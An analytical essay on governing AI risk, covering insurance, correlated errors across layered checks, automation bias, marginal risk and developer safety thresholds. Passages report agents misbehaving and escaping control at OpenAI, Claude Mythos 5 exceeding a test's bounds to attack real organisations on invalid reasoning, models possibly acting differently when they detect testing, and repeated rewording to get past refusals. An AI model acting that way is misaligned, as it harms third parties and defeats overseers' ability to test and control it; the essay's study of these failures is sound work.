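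Insurance can make faults harder to study. The lawyers who manage the response to a cyberattack often come from firms that the insurer has approved. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods found that these lawyers discourage investigators from writing reports, because an opponent might obtain them in court. The customer may then lack a clear account of what to fix, and other companies learn nothing from the attack.

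CSIS wants a national database of AI incidents, modelled on one that collects pilots' confidential reports of near misses. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to make standardised reporting compulsory. Either would give insurers better data than their own claims do, though a compulsory scheme is more likely to include the incidents that companies most want to hide. CSIS also wants governments to license independent bodies to verify AI systems. Fathom, the non-profit that developed that idea, sponsored CSIS's research, but the case for better data doesn't depend on Fathom's proposal.

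### Losses larger than a company's assets

Bankruptcy limits what a company can lose, and so limits what it will spend on safety. Suppose a company with $50 million in assets runs a system that has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. A precaution costing $2 million a year would halve that chance and so prevent $5 million of expected harm a year. But the company can lose only $50 million, so the precaution would save it just $250,000 a year on average, and the company would not pay for it.

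The company also won't choose to insure the full $1 billion. A fair premium would be at least $10 million a year, while going uninsured has an expected cost to the company of only $500,000. If the law required full cover, an insurer could cut the premium by about $5 million in return for the precaution, and the company would then spend the $2 million it costs. Compulsory insurance can therefore make the precaution worthwhile for the company when liability alone cannot. This works only if an insurer is willing to sell $1 billion of cover and can check that the company has taken the precaution.

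Trout recommends requiring only the leading AI developers to carry insurance, and only for catastrophic risks, preferably through a specialised mutual, an insurer that its customers own. A single specialist could afford expert inspectors and would not risk losing customers to a laxer rival. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its own parent, because no outsider would then have money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives.

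### Nuclear liability as a model

American nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made the industry insurable, and it now divides the cost of an accident into layers:

1. Private insurance pays the first $500 million or so.
2. If that runs out, every operator contributes up to about $160 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. With about 95 reactors, this raises roughly $15 billion.
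3. The law caps the industry's liability at that point, and Congress has undertaken to decide how to compensate any remaining victims.

The second layer gives each operator a financial interest in its competitors' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer requires them to be members. Federal inspectors also supervise every plant, so insurance does not replace regulation there.

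According to CSIS, a July 2026 report by AIUC, several insurance companies and researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and RAND outlined a similar scheme for AI. Private insurance would cover roughly the first $500 million of losses, and an industry fund would hold tens of billions more. If six developers shared a $20 billion fund equally, each could owe about $3.3 billion for a rival's accident, which would give them a strong reason to demand inspections of one another's models.

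Copying the nuclear scheme for AI would be difficult. Reactors are few and stay in one place, whereas thousands of companies may build the same model into their products, and a court may struggle to decide whether the model or the product caused the harm. The law would also need to define in advance which failures count, to avoid disputes like the one between Merck and its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war covered a 2017 cyberattack. About $1.4 billion was at stake, and they settled only in January 2024.

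A cap also brings back moral hazard, because the industry does not pay for harm above it. An article in Noema considers an AI accident that kills a million people. American regulators have valued a life at $11.6 million, which would put the loss at $11.6 trillion, or 580 times a $20 billion fund. A developer would contribute the same amount for that accident as for one costing $21 billion, so its premium would give it no extra reason to prevent the larger one. To prevent the larger accident, a government would have to limit the dangerous work directly.

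## Whether several imperfect checks add up to a reliable one

Customers, regulators, auditors and insurers all miss some errors, and so do the people and programs that check an AI system's work inside a company. Defenders and critics of AI can largely agree on that. They first disagree about what several imperfect checks achieve together. Defenders expect each check to catch most of what the last one missed. The psychologist James Reason compared such checks to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up. Critics reply that the holes often line up because the checks share the same weaknesses.

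### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors and two checks each miss 10% of them. The first check misses 100. If the checks are independent, the second is as likely to catch those 100 errors as any others, so both checks miss 10 errors, or 1% of the total.

Now suppose the second check struggles with the same errors as the first. It misses 60 of the 100 that the first check missed, but only 40 of the other 900. It still misses 100 of the 1,000, so its own record looks as good as before. But the two checks together now miss 60 errors, or 6%. In general:

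P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first missed)

P stands for probability and the vertical bar for "given that". Multiplying the two checks' miss rates means assuming that the second check is as good at catching errors the first one missed as it is at catching other errors. This assumption matters more as checks are added. Five independent checks that each miss 10% of errors would let through one in 100,000. If the first check misses 10% but each later check misses 60% of the errors that reach it, the five would let through about one in 77.

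Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use an equivalent formula, in which p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

With no correlation, only the first term remains. In the example above, ρ is about 0.56.

These sums leave out false alarms, which also accumulate. If either of two independent checks can flag a case, and each wrongly flags 5% of good cases, together they flag nearly 10%. False alarms may be a nuisance in a laboratory, but they are the main harm in a search for benefit fraud. If an agency required both checks to agree before it accused anyone, it would falsely accuse only 0.25% of good cases, but it would miss 19% of real fraud instead of 1%.

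### The case for an AI check on people

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, makes the strongest case for combining imperfect checks. Other researchers had tested whether AI models could spot hazards in scientific laboratories. None of the models scored above 70%, and the researchers concluded that they were unsafe to use there. Radpour objects that the models were tested alone, whereas a laboratory would use one alongside a person. People miss hazards when they are tired, absorbed in a task or used to cutting a corner. A program does not get tired, and even a clumsy warning from it can make someone look again.

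Suppose a researcher misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 30%. By Radpour's calculation, 6% of hazards get past both. On a night shift, when the researcher misses half, 15% get past both. Although the AI misses more than the rested researcher does, it catches most of the hazards the researcher misses, so it helps most when the researcher is at their worst. Radpour judges the AI by how much safer it makes the whole system.

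This argument doesn't require AI to be better than people or anywhere near perfect. But Radpour's figures come from multiplying the miss rates, which assumes that the AI's errors are independent of the researcher's. If the AI misses every hazard that the researcher misses, the pair still misses 20% and the AI adds nothing. Radpour accepts that errors become correlated when people defer uncritically to the AI, and calls this the most dangerous situation. The benefit therefore depends on how far the errors overlap and on whether people keep looking for hazards after the AI has checked.

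### How often AI models share mistakes

Many companies use one AI model to check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

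Unlike the 60% in the earlier example, this 60% is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The formula uses the chance that the second model is wrong when the first is. Suppose one model gets 100 questions wrong and a second gets 50 of those wrong too. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of the 50, an operator who checks only the questions where the models disagree will see 70 of the first model's errors and miss 30.

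Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Part of the reason may be harmless, since good models get the easy questions right and some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Whatever the reason, shared errors weaken checking. When one model graded others, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it shared the mistake.

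Buying the second model from another developer may do little to reduce the errors that both models miss. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models that judged whether claims were true, reading the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different model families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But both models in a mixed pair still accepted 8.9% of false claims, barely fewer than the 9.8% for same-family pairs, and with another way of reading the verdicts the mixed pairs did slightly worse. This is because, in the formula, how often both models are wrong also depends on how often each is wrong, so a second model whose errors are less correlated helps little if it makes more of them.

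Larger panels have the same trouble. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is roughly:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the judges had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

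Kohli treated the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the public. But the panel was also worth only two votes on a test with fixed answers. It scored 92.7% on that test, while the best model scored 95.5%. By a rougher estimate, panels of ten people were worth four to six votes.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar failure of voting. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The panel may be more useful for flagging questions for review, because at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. If a firm sent every question on which the models disagreed to a lawyer, wrong answers would go unreviewed on at most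 1.6% of questions, though the lawyer would have many to review.

Correlations between pairs of checks can still understate how often every check fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models implied a rate of 2.3%. No vote or other way of choosing among the models' answers could have scored above 94.8%. Seventeen is a small number, and the answer key may have been wrong for a few of those problems, but adding more checks doesn't help with errors that every check misses.

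### Many employers using one algorithm

When one employer wrongly rejects a job applicant, the next employer serves as a kind of second check. That check is worth less if both employers use the same software, a situation researchers call algorithmic monoculture.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that it can harm employers as well. In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, to hire the best remaining candidate on their list. They can use their own recruiters or a shared algorithm that is more accurate. An invented example with one strong candidate and two weak ones shows the problem:

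| Where the ranking puts the strong candidate | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own recruiters | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Shared algorithm | 55% | 25% | 20% |

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its first two choices, so one of them gets the strong candidate 80% of the time. If each uses its own recruiters, the first firm hires the strong candidate 50% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's recruiters judge the remaining two candidates independently and prefer the strong one 65% of the time. One of the firms therefore gets the strong candidate 82.5% of the time, so the more accurate algorithm gives a worse result overall. Yet each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to stop.

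In this example the algorithm is only slightly better than the recruiters. If it ranked the strong candidate first 70% of the time and second 20% of the time, the firms would succeed 90% of the time and monoculture would be worth having.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied real decisions, using records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The company pymetrics screened all the applicants by scoring how they played a set of online games. Its software rejected 41.8% of applications on average. Of the people who applied for ten positions, it rejected 4% for all ten. If the decisions had been independent and every position had the average rejection rate, the figure would have been about one in 6,000. That comparison is rough because rejection rates differed between positions, but the researchers also found more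 such rejections than chance would produce after accounting for those differences.

Some of this overlap is legitimate, since a person who is unsuited to ten similar jobs should be rejected for all of them. The study did not measure who would have done the jobs well, so it cannot distinguish these people from good applicants wrongly screened out by the games. The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, and every applicant passed at least 52. But applicants would have needed to apply for about 25 related positions to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

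*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) disputes how much harm monoculture causes. Firms with vacancies keep hiring after their first choices have gone elsewhere, so an applicant rejected by one firm may still get a job at another. Monoculture may change who is unemployed without changing how many people are. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds a limit to the overall loss in one model of a hiring market. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had more offers to choose from.

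These are good replies about total employment, but an applicant whom the software misjudges still has no second check and may keep losing jobs to others for the same bad reason.

### Whether people catch a machine's errors

Organisations often make a person the last check on an AI system. The main doubt about this is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

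Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
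| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave a wrong rating in more than half of the cases where they most needed to overrule the software. The software was wrong 30% of the time, which no hospital would knowingly accept, so these figures can't be used to predict what happens in a clinic. Radiologists might be less alert if errors were rarer.

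In some tasks, experience can fully protect people from being misled by AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans on which an AI had marked some harmless features as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

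In an experiment with 2,784 people, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants were also less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. A better AI can make the person checking it perform worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that recruiters with high-quality AI read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. People also make mistakes that no AI suggested, as the remote worker in the Austin school bus case may have done.

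### When a person improves the result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But they did worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the two was better alone. Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
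|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

With the birds, people knew enough to tell when the AI was wrong. With the hotel reviews, the error rate was 45% for people alone, 27% for the AI alone and 31% for the two together. Across all the experiments, the combination did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Radpour's case for an AI that checks people is therefore better supported than the common promise that a person will check the AI. If the pattern holds, that promise will become less credible as AI improves.

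Earlier research found that people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that this would hold, pointing out that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 by themselves showed no overall loss. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, analysed 420 papers on generative AI and found the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations and, in the experiments that also tested AI alone, trailed the better of the two by 0.35. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small checks by the researchers, so some of the data may be wrong. The combination did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task.

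All these figures are averages, and a reviewer may be useful mainly in rare cases. A reviewer who wrongly overrules a system on twenty small matters but stops one wrongful arrest has lowered overall accuracy and may still have been worth employing. An organisation that defends human review on these grounds should be able to show that its reviewers do stop serious errors.

### Rules that require human oversight

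Governments rarely ask for such evidence. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. People mostly cannot do what the policies expect, and automation bias persists even after training. The policies also create a false sense of security, which helps agencies justify faulty algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm, while the official who approves a wrong decision takes the blame for a system that someone else chose.

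Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to approve the plan through a democratic process. Having a human reviewer does not show that oversight works, since 44% of Michigan's fraud findings that involved an employee were wrong. Green's process would be slow for minor uses, but it puts the burden of proof on the agency, which can run the tests.

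How the organisation arranges the work also affects whether the checks are independent. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* distinguishes an AI that reads a mammogram separately, one that sorts examinations by risk beforehand, and one that advises the radiologist during the reading, which interacts most with the radiologist's judgement. A radiologist who records an opinion before seeing the AI's cannot copy its mistake, although this takes longer and the two may still overlook the same faint tumour.

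### Outside checks that share a blind spot

The formula applies to institutions too. When hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant who never learns that a program made the decision, the employer keeps buying it, the regulator receives no complaint and the insurer receives no claim. The three checks fail together because each depends on the applicant finding out.

A check adds much more when it has its own source of information. The cameras on Austin's school buses exposed Waymo's violations because they did not depend on the company, the passengers or a crash report. For the same reason, outside auditors who collect their own evidence should be more useful than those who read what the company selects.

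### How to measure what a layer adds

An organisation can find out whether each check adds protection by planting known errors in ordinary work and counting how many that check catches. Airports do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices them. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a similar method for trainee doctors, which counts how often their answers match an AI interpretation that the researchers know is wrong.

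The figure that matters is the second check's success with errors that the first one missed:

added protection = 1 − (errors both miss ÷ errors the first misses)

In the opening example, the second check catches 90% of all errors but only 40% of those that get past the first. A company that advertises the 90% is giving a true figure, but it doesn't show how much the second check adds to the first. If the second check catches 40 of 100 planted errors that the first check missed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 50%, which rules out 90%. The company should also count how often each check flags good work.

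Testing checks with planted errors takes much less work than searching for real ones. Suppose that 5% of cases contain an error, and an expert wants to know whether two checks together miss 1% or 6% of errors. The expert could re-examine 10,000 cases that both checks had approved, and would find about 5 errors if the checks miss 1%, or about 31 if they miss 6%. With 500 planted errors, the checks would miss about 5 or about 30, which is almost the same difference. But planted errors test only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought of, so the expert should still re-examine a small random sample of approved cases.

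Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test for shared errors when nobody knows the right answers. They ask two models separately about a pair of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share at least one error. The test gives only a minimum number of shared errors, because it can't distinguish two models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one from two models that are right.

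Adding a second check can also make people less careful with the first. Suppose a clerk who works alone misses 10% of errors, but misses 20% after learning that a colleague will check the file. If the colleague misses 60% of those, the two together miss 12%, which is worse than the clerk alone. Testing each check separately would not reveal this. The organisation would have to plant errors in the files, assign some files at random to the clerk alone and the others to both, make sure the clerk knows which files the colleague will check, and compare how many errors get through.

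## General-purpose AI, where errors are hard to count and developers set the limits

A benefits agency can plant known errors in a stack of claims because it knows what a correct decision looks like. Nobody can do this for everything people ask of a general-purpose model, which may translate a letter, advise a patient and, working as an agent, spend hours changing files on a company's computers.

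Crash rates for robotaxis are informative because the cars all do one job, the company records the miles, people drive the same streets, and most crashes are unintended. General-purpose models and agents usually meet none of these conditions, so arguments that rest on counted errors apply to them only in part.

### No fixed task

Risk management normally begins with stating what a system is for. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most AI risk standards date from when a system had one narrow purpose. With a general-purpose model, an assessor also has to consider uses that the developer never intended. The model's abilities also depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

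A general-purpose model has no fixed task, so its overall error rate can change even if the model stays the same. Suppose a chatbot gets 1% of cooking questions and 10% of tax questions wrong. If a tenth of the questions it gets are about tax and the rest are about cooking, its error rate is 1.9%. If half are about tax, as might happen in the week before a filing deadline, the rate is 5.5%.

Errors are easier to count when an organisation uses a general-purpose model for a single task. An agency that uses one only to read payslips can count the payslips, check a sample and compare the result with its clerks' work. The arguments about error rates apply to that agency's decision to use the model, just as they apply to robotaxis, but not to the developer's decision to release the model for general use.

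### OpenAI's 19 published cases

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company took months to discover and disclose two of the latest cases, which it rated "critical".

Nobody outside OpenAI can turn the 19 cases into an error rate, because the company has not published how much work its agents did. The agents misbehaved in about one task in 530 if they carried out 10,000 tasks, and about one in 530,000 if they carried out 10 million. It also isn't obvious whether to count tasks or actions. An agent may take thousands of actions over two days to finish one task, and it could misbehave in any of them. Counting per task therefore makes agents with long jobs look dangerous, while counting per action makes agents that take many trivial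 steps look safer than they are.

The 19 cases are also only those that OpenAI found and decided to publish. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that employees can flag an incident for disclosure and that the company's own Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Both numbers may be right if the state and the company are counting different things.

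A trend in such cases would be just as hard to interpret. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced an internal process for reporting safety problems in September. If OpenAI publishes more cases next year, its agents may have become worse, or its staff may have become better at reporting problems. American regulators have the same difficulty with robotaxi companies that report crashes but no mileage.

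OpenAI could probably supply the missing figure. According to EconoTimes, it now monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools, so it should know how many tasks its monitors covered. If it published that number with the incidents sorted by severity, outsiders could calculate a minimum rate of misconduct for each model and compare them.

### The UK institute's test of Claude Mythos 5

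Testers can calculate an error rate because they decide how many times to run a test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. The institute found no real-world harm but treated the incident as serious.

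The 21% figure is a poor guide to ordinary uses, such as tidying a spreadsheet, because the exercise called for hacking, the testers had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's safeguards for generally released models were off.

The figure also can't be compared with a human rate, because nobody has counted how often human security testers attack strangers during exercises. A tester who did so would probably lose their job and might face prosecution.

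The model's misconduct also did not resemble a random accident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in other companies' models.

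A tyre is as likely to burst on a test track as on a similar road, but an AI model may behave differently if it judges that it is being tested. In the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 and more often stated that they were being tested. The attack rate alone cannot show whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising a test.

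Some users also try to cause errors. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99.9% of the time, an attacker who keeps rewording the request has a 63% chance of success within 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance within 3,000, assuming each attempt is independent. The attacker can then share the wording that worked. Multiplying the error rate by the number of ordinary requests would badly understate this risk.

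### How marginal risk works

When developers cannot state an error rate, they often compare risks instead. Marginal risk is the difference that a system makes to a chosen starting point:

marginal risk = risk with the system − risk with only the tools already available

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out six steps for estimating it, in a paper about models that anyone can download. Applied to scam emails, the steps are:

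1. Name the threat, such as criminals using a model to write convincing scams.
2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without the model.
3. Identify existing defences, such as spam filters and banks' fraud checks.
4. Gather evidence of how much the model adds despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

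This is a sensible way to judge a single release. If the public library has a book on picking locks, a model that explains how to do it adds almost nothing to the risk of burglary, and withholding the model would inconvenience locksmiths without stopping burglars.

The method can go wrong over a series of releases, because each new model becomes part of the starting point for the next. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a certain kind of disaster. A developer may release a model if it raises that chance by no more than a tenth, compared with the models people already use. Every release goes right up to the limit:

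| Release | Chance of disaster each year | Rise since the previous release | Rise since before the first release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00% | | |
| 1st | 1.10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5th | 1.61% | 10% | 61% |
| 10th | 2.59% | 10% | 159% |
| 20th | 6.73% | 10% | 573% |

A disaster is nearly seven times as likely after 20 releases, even though every release complies with the rule. If two companies take turns releasing models, and each compares its new model with the other's latest one, they reach that increase after only ten releases each.

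Tests would probably miss the small increase in risk from each new model. Researchers can estimate marginal risk by giving a difficult task to two groups, one using the new model and the other using older tools. If 5% succeed with the older tools and 5.5% with the new model, the researchers would need about 31,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With 100 in each group, they would usually find no significant increase, and they could honestly report that result for 20 new models in a row.

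Comparing a new model with the tools available at a fixed date, such as 2022, would show the total increase in risk since then. But it would not show what a developer achieves by withholding one model now, when people can already use its rivals. Developers therefore need to compare each model with both the older tools and current rivals, and to set a limit on the total increase in risk.

French rail authorities also compare each new line with existing systems, but they raise the standard as the technology improves. Comparing AI models with their rivals can lower the standard, because the least careful company's release lowers it for everyone and competition gives other companies a reason to follow. Ziosi and colleagues warn that some emerging safety practices for advanced AI may undermine established risk management, in which an organisation chooses its criteria for acceptable risk at the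 planning stage. Judging each release against rivals' existing models is hard to reconcile with choosing those criteria in advance.

### The case for letting developers set thresholds

Developers can also decide how capable a model may become before it needs stronger safeguards. In 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described a process in which a company would specify risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause if the safeguards were not in place.

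OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such thresholds. The company does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. In September 2026, Astra became the first model to be rated Critical, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, it could find unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person's help at every stage.

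Capability thresholds don't require an error rate, because a company can test what a model can do without knowing how often it will cause harm. But they don't specify how much risk may remain, because the word "sufficiently" sets no numerical limit.

The best reason for developers to make these decisions themselves is that their staff see a model months before anyone else does and have the records of its training and behaviour. Developers can also act quickly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August, a month after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was tightening its controls and rewriting its rules, and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. European lawmakers, by contrast, postponed their rules on high-risk systems in 2026 by up to 16 months.

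OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the resulting system, in which a model and its safeguards must pass one review before moving from research to use by employees and another before public release. According to EconoTimes's summary, the company had held back several models that needed more time to meet its safety standards, including GPT-6.1 Astra. It had also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited internet access. These decisions delayed products and are evidence that a company can enforce its own limits.

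OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have to justify any advanced reinforcement learning run in structured safety documentation before it continues. The paper treats full safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

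The nuclear comparison supports only part of the developers' argument. A British nuclear operator writes its own safety case because it knows the plant best, but the Office for Nuclear Regulation assesses the safety case and can refuse permission to go ahead. That knowledge is a good reason for operators to write the safety case, but it doesn't follow that they should also decide whether it is good enough.

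### The objection that tolerable risk is society's question

Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, starts from an international standard that defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, with society's current values determining what is tolerable. A computer system, by contrast, is secure if it stays out of the states that its owner's policy forbids. A gun in a safe that only its owner can open is secure, but whether people are safe from it depends on the owner and on laws, training and customs.

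Singhal argues that, by these definitions, what developers call safety is closer to security. A developer draws a boundary, trains the model to stay within it and watches for breaches. The "conscience fallacy" is the belief that a system is safe because developers have installed a conscience in its most visible part, the model. A well-trained model can refuse a request it recognises as harmful, but it can't verify what a user intends or what other software does with its answer.

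Developers' frameworks already cover harm in use and assign responsibility within the company. Singhal accepts this as a starting point but objects that the developer chooses which risks to consider, sets the thresholds and judges its own safeguards sufficient. The developer therefore decides which risks everyone else should tolerate, even though its own conduct is in question.

Singhal leaves open how well the safeguards work, which is a large concession because a cautious company might set a stricter limit than a legislature would. But the people exposed to the risk had no say in the limit and cannot replace those who set it, as voters can replace legislators.

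Legislation has so far left most of this power with the developers. California requires the largest ones to publish their own frameworks and follow them, but lets each company choose what to promise. In a document explaining how it meets the Californian and European rules, OpenAI (2026) stated that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

One of Singhal's proposals is that incident reports state who made the relevant decisions as well as what the model did. This would improve the reports at almost no expense. In the British test, for instance, people chose to leave internet access on. A reader who knows who made that choice, and why, can judge whether the fix deals with the cause.

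Under a more drastic proposal, developers who register their training and operating practices with a public authority would be assessed against a recognised standard. Those who keep their practices secret would be legally responsible for every reported harm unless they could show that their model did not cause it. This would give companies a strong reason to register. It would also place the burden of proof on developers, whose own logs are often the best evidence of what their models did. But a company may be unable to disprove a vague report, so courts would still need to demand some evidence from the person making the claim.

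### Risk budgets

A legislature or regulator could set a limit on total risk and leave companies to work out how to stay within it. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, give this idea a mathematical form. They define risk as expected harm, divide it among a system's data, hardware and model, and require:

data risk + hardware risk + model risk ≤ total budget

Suppose the budget is $10 million of expected harm a year, split into $3 million for data, $1 million for hardware and $6 million for the model. If the estimates are $2 million, $0.5 million and $7 million, the system passes because the total is $9.5 million, even though the model exceeds its share. Banerjee and Raju propose software that would continually update these estimates from the system's behaviour and restrict its components to keep the risk within the budget.

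A fixed budget would prevent the slow rise in risk in the marginal-risk example. If the regulator capped the yearly chance of disaster at 2%, the seventh release would bring it to 1.95% and the eighth would exceed the cap. But the regulator would have to decide how to share the budget among companies. If it gave every developer the same allowance, total risk would grow with the number of developers.

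Measuring harm is the harder problem. Banerjee and Raju's software never observes harm directly, their guarantees hold only under stated assumptions, and someone still has to specify what counts as harm and how much is acceptable. An agency could make reasonable estimates for a payslip reader, but two competent analysts might differ by a factor of a hundred on a disaster that has never happened. A company could then stay within almost any limit by choosing the lower estimate.

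OpenAI has proposed limits on capability that all developers would share. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a 10% chance has a perplexity of 10. At 12.5%, the perplexity is 8. Perplexity is much easier to measure than the probability of a disaster. But two models with the same score can differ greatly in how often they ignore instructions, and further training can make a model a more capable agent without making it better at predicting text.

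In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI accepts part of Singhal's objection, writing that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Approval before release

Governments could also require developers to get permission before releasing an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would do this in the United States, as Transformer reported in December 2026. OpenAI has asked for mandatory national safety rules. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment, which is a weaker power than blocking their release.

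Without such a law, official testing depends on the developer's consent. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that in September Anthropic released a model without giving it to the institute, for the first time. A compulsory system would close that gap, but an approving authority would face several difficulties:

- It would need a pass mark. Aviation regulators can specify how rarely a part may fail because they know what the part is for. A model's approver would have to choose which of its countless uses to test.
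- Models change quickly. OpenAI gave Astra its Critical rating on 1 September and had reached GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, so a three-month review would have finished after the company had moved on.
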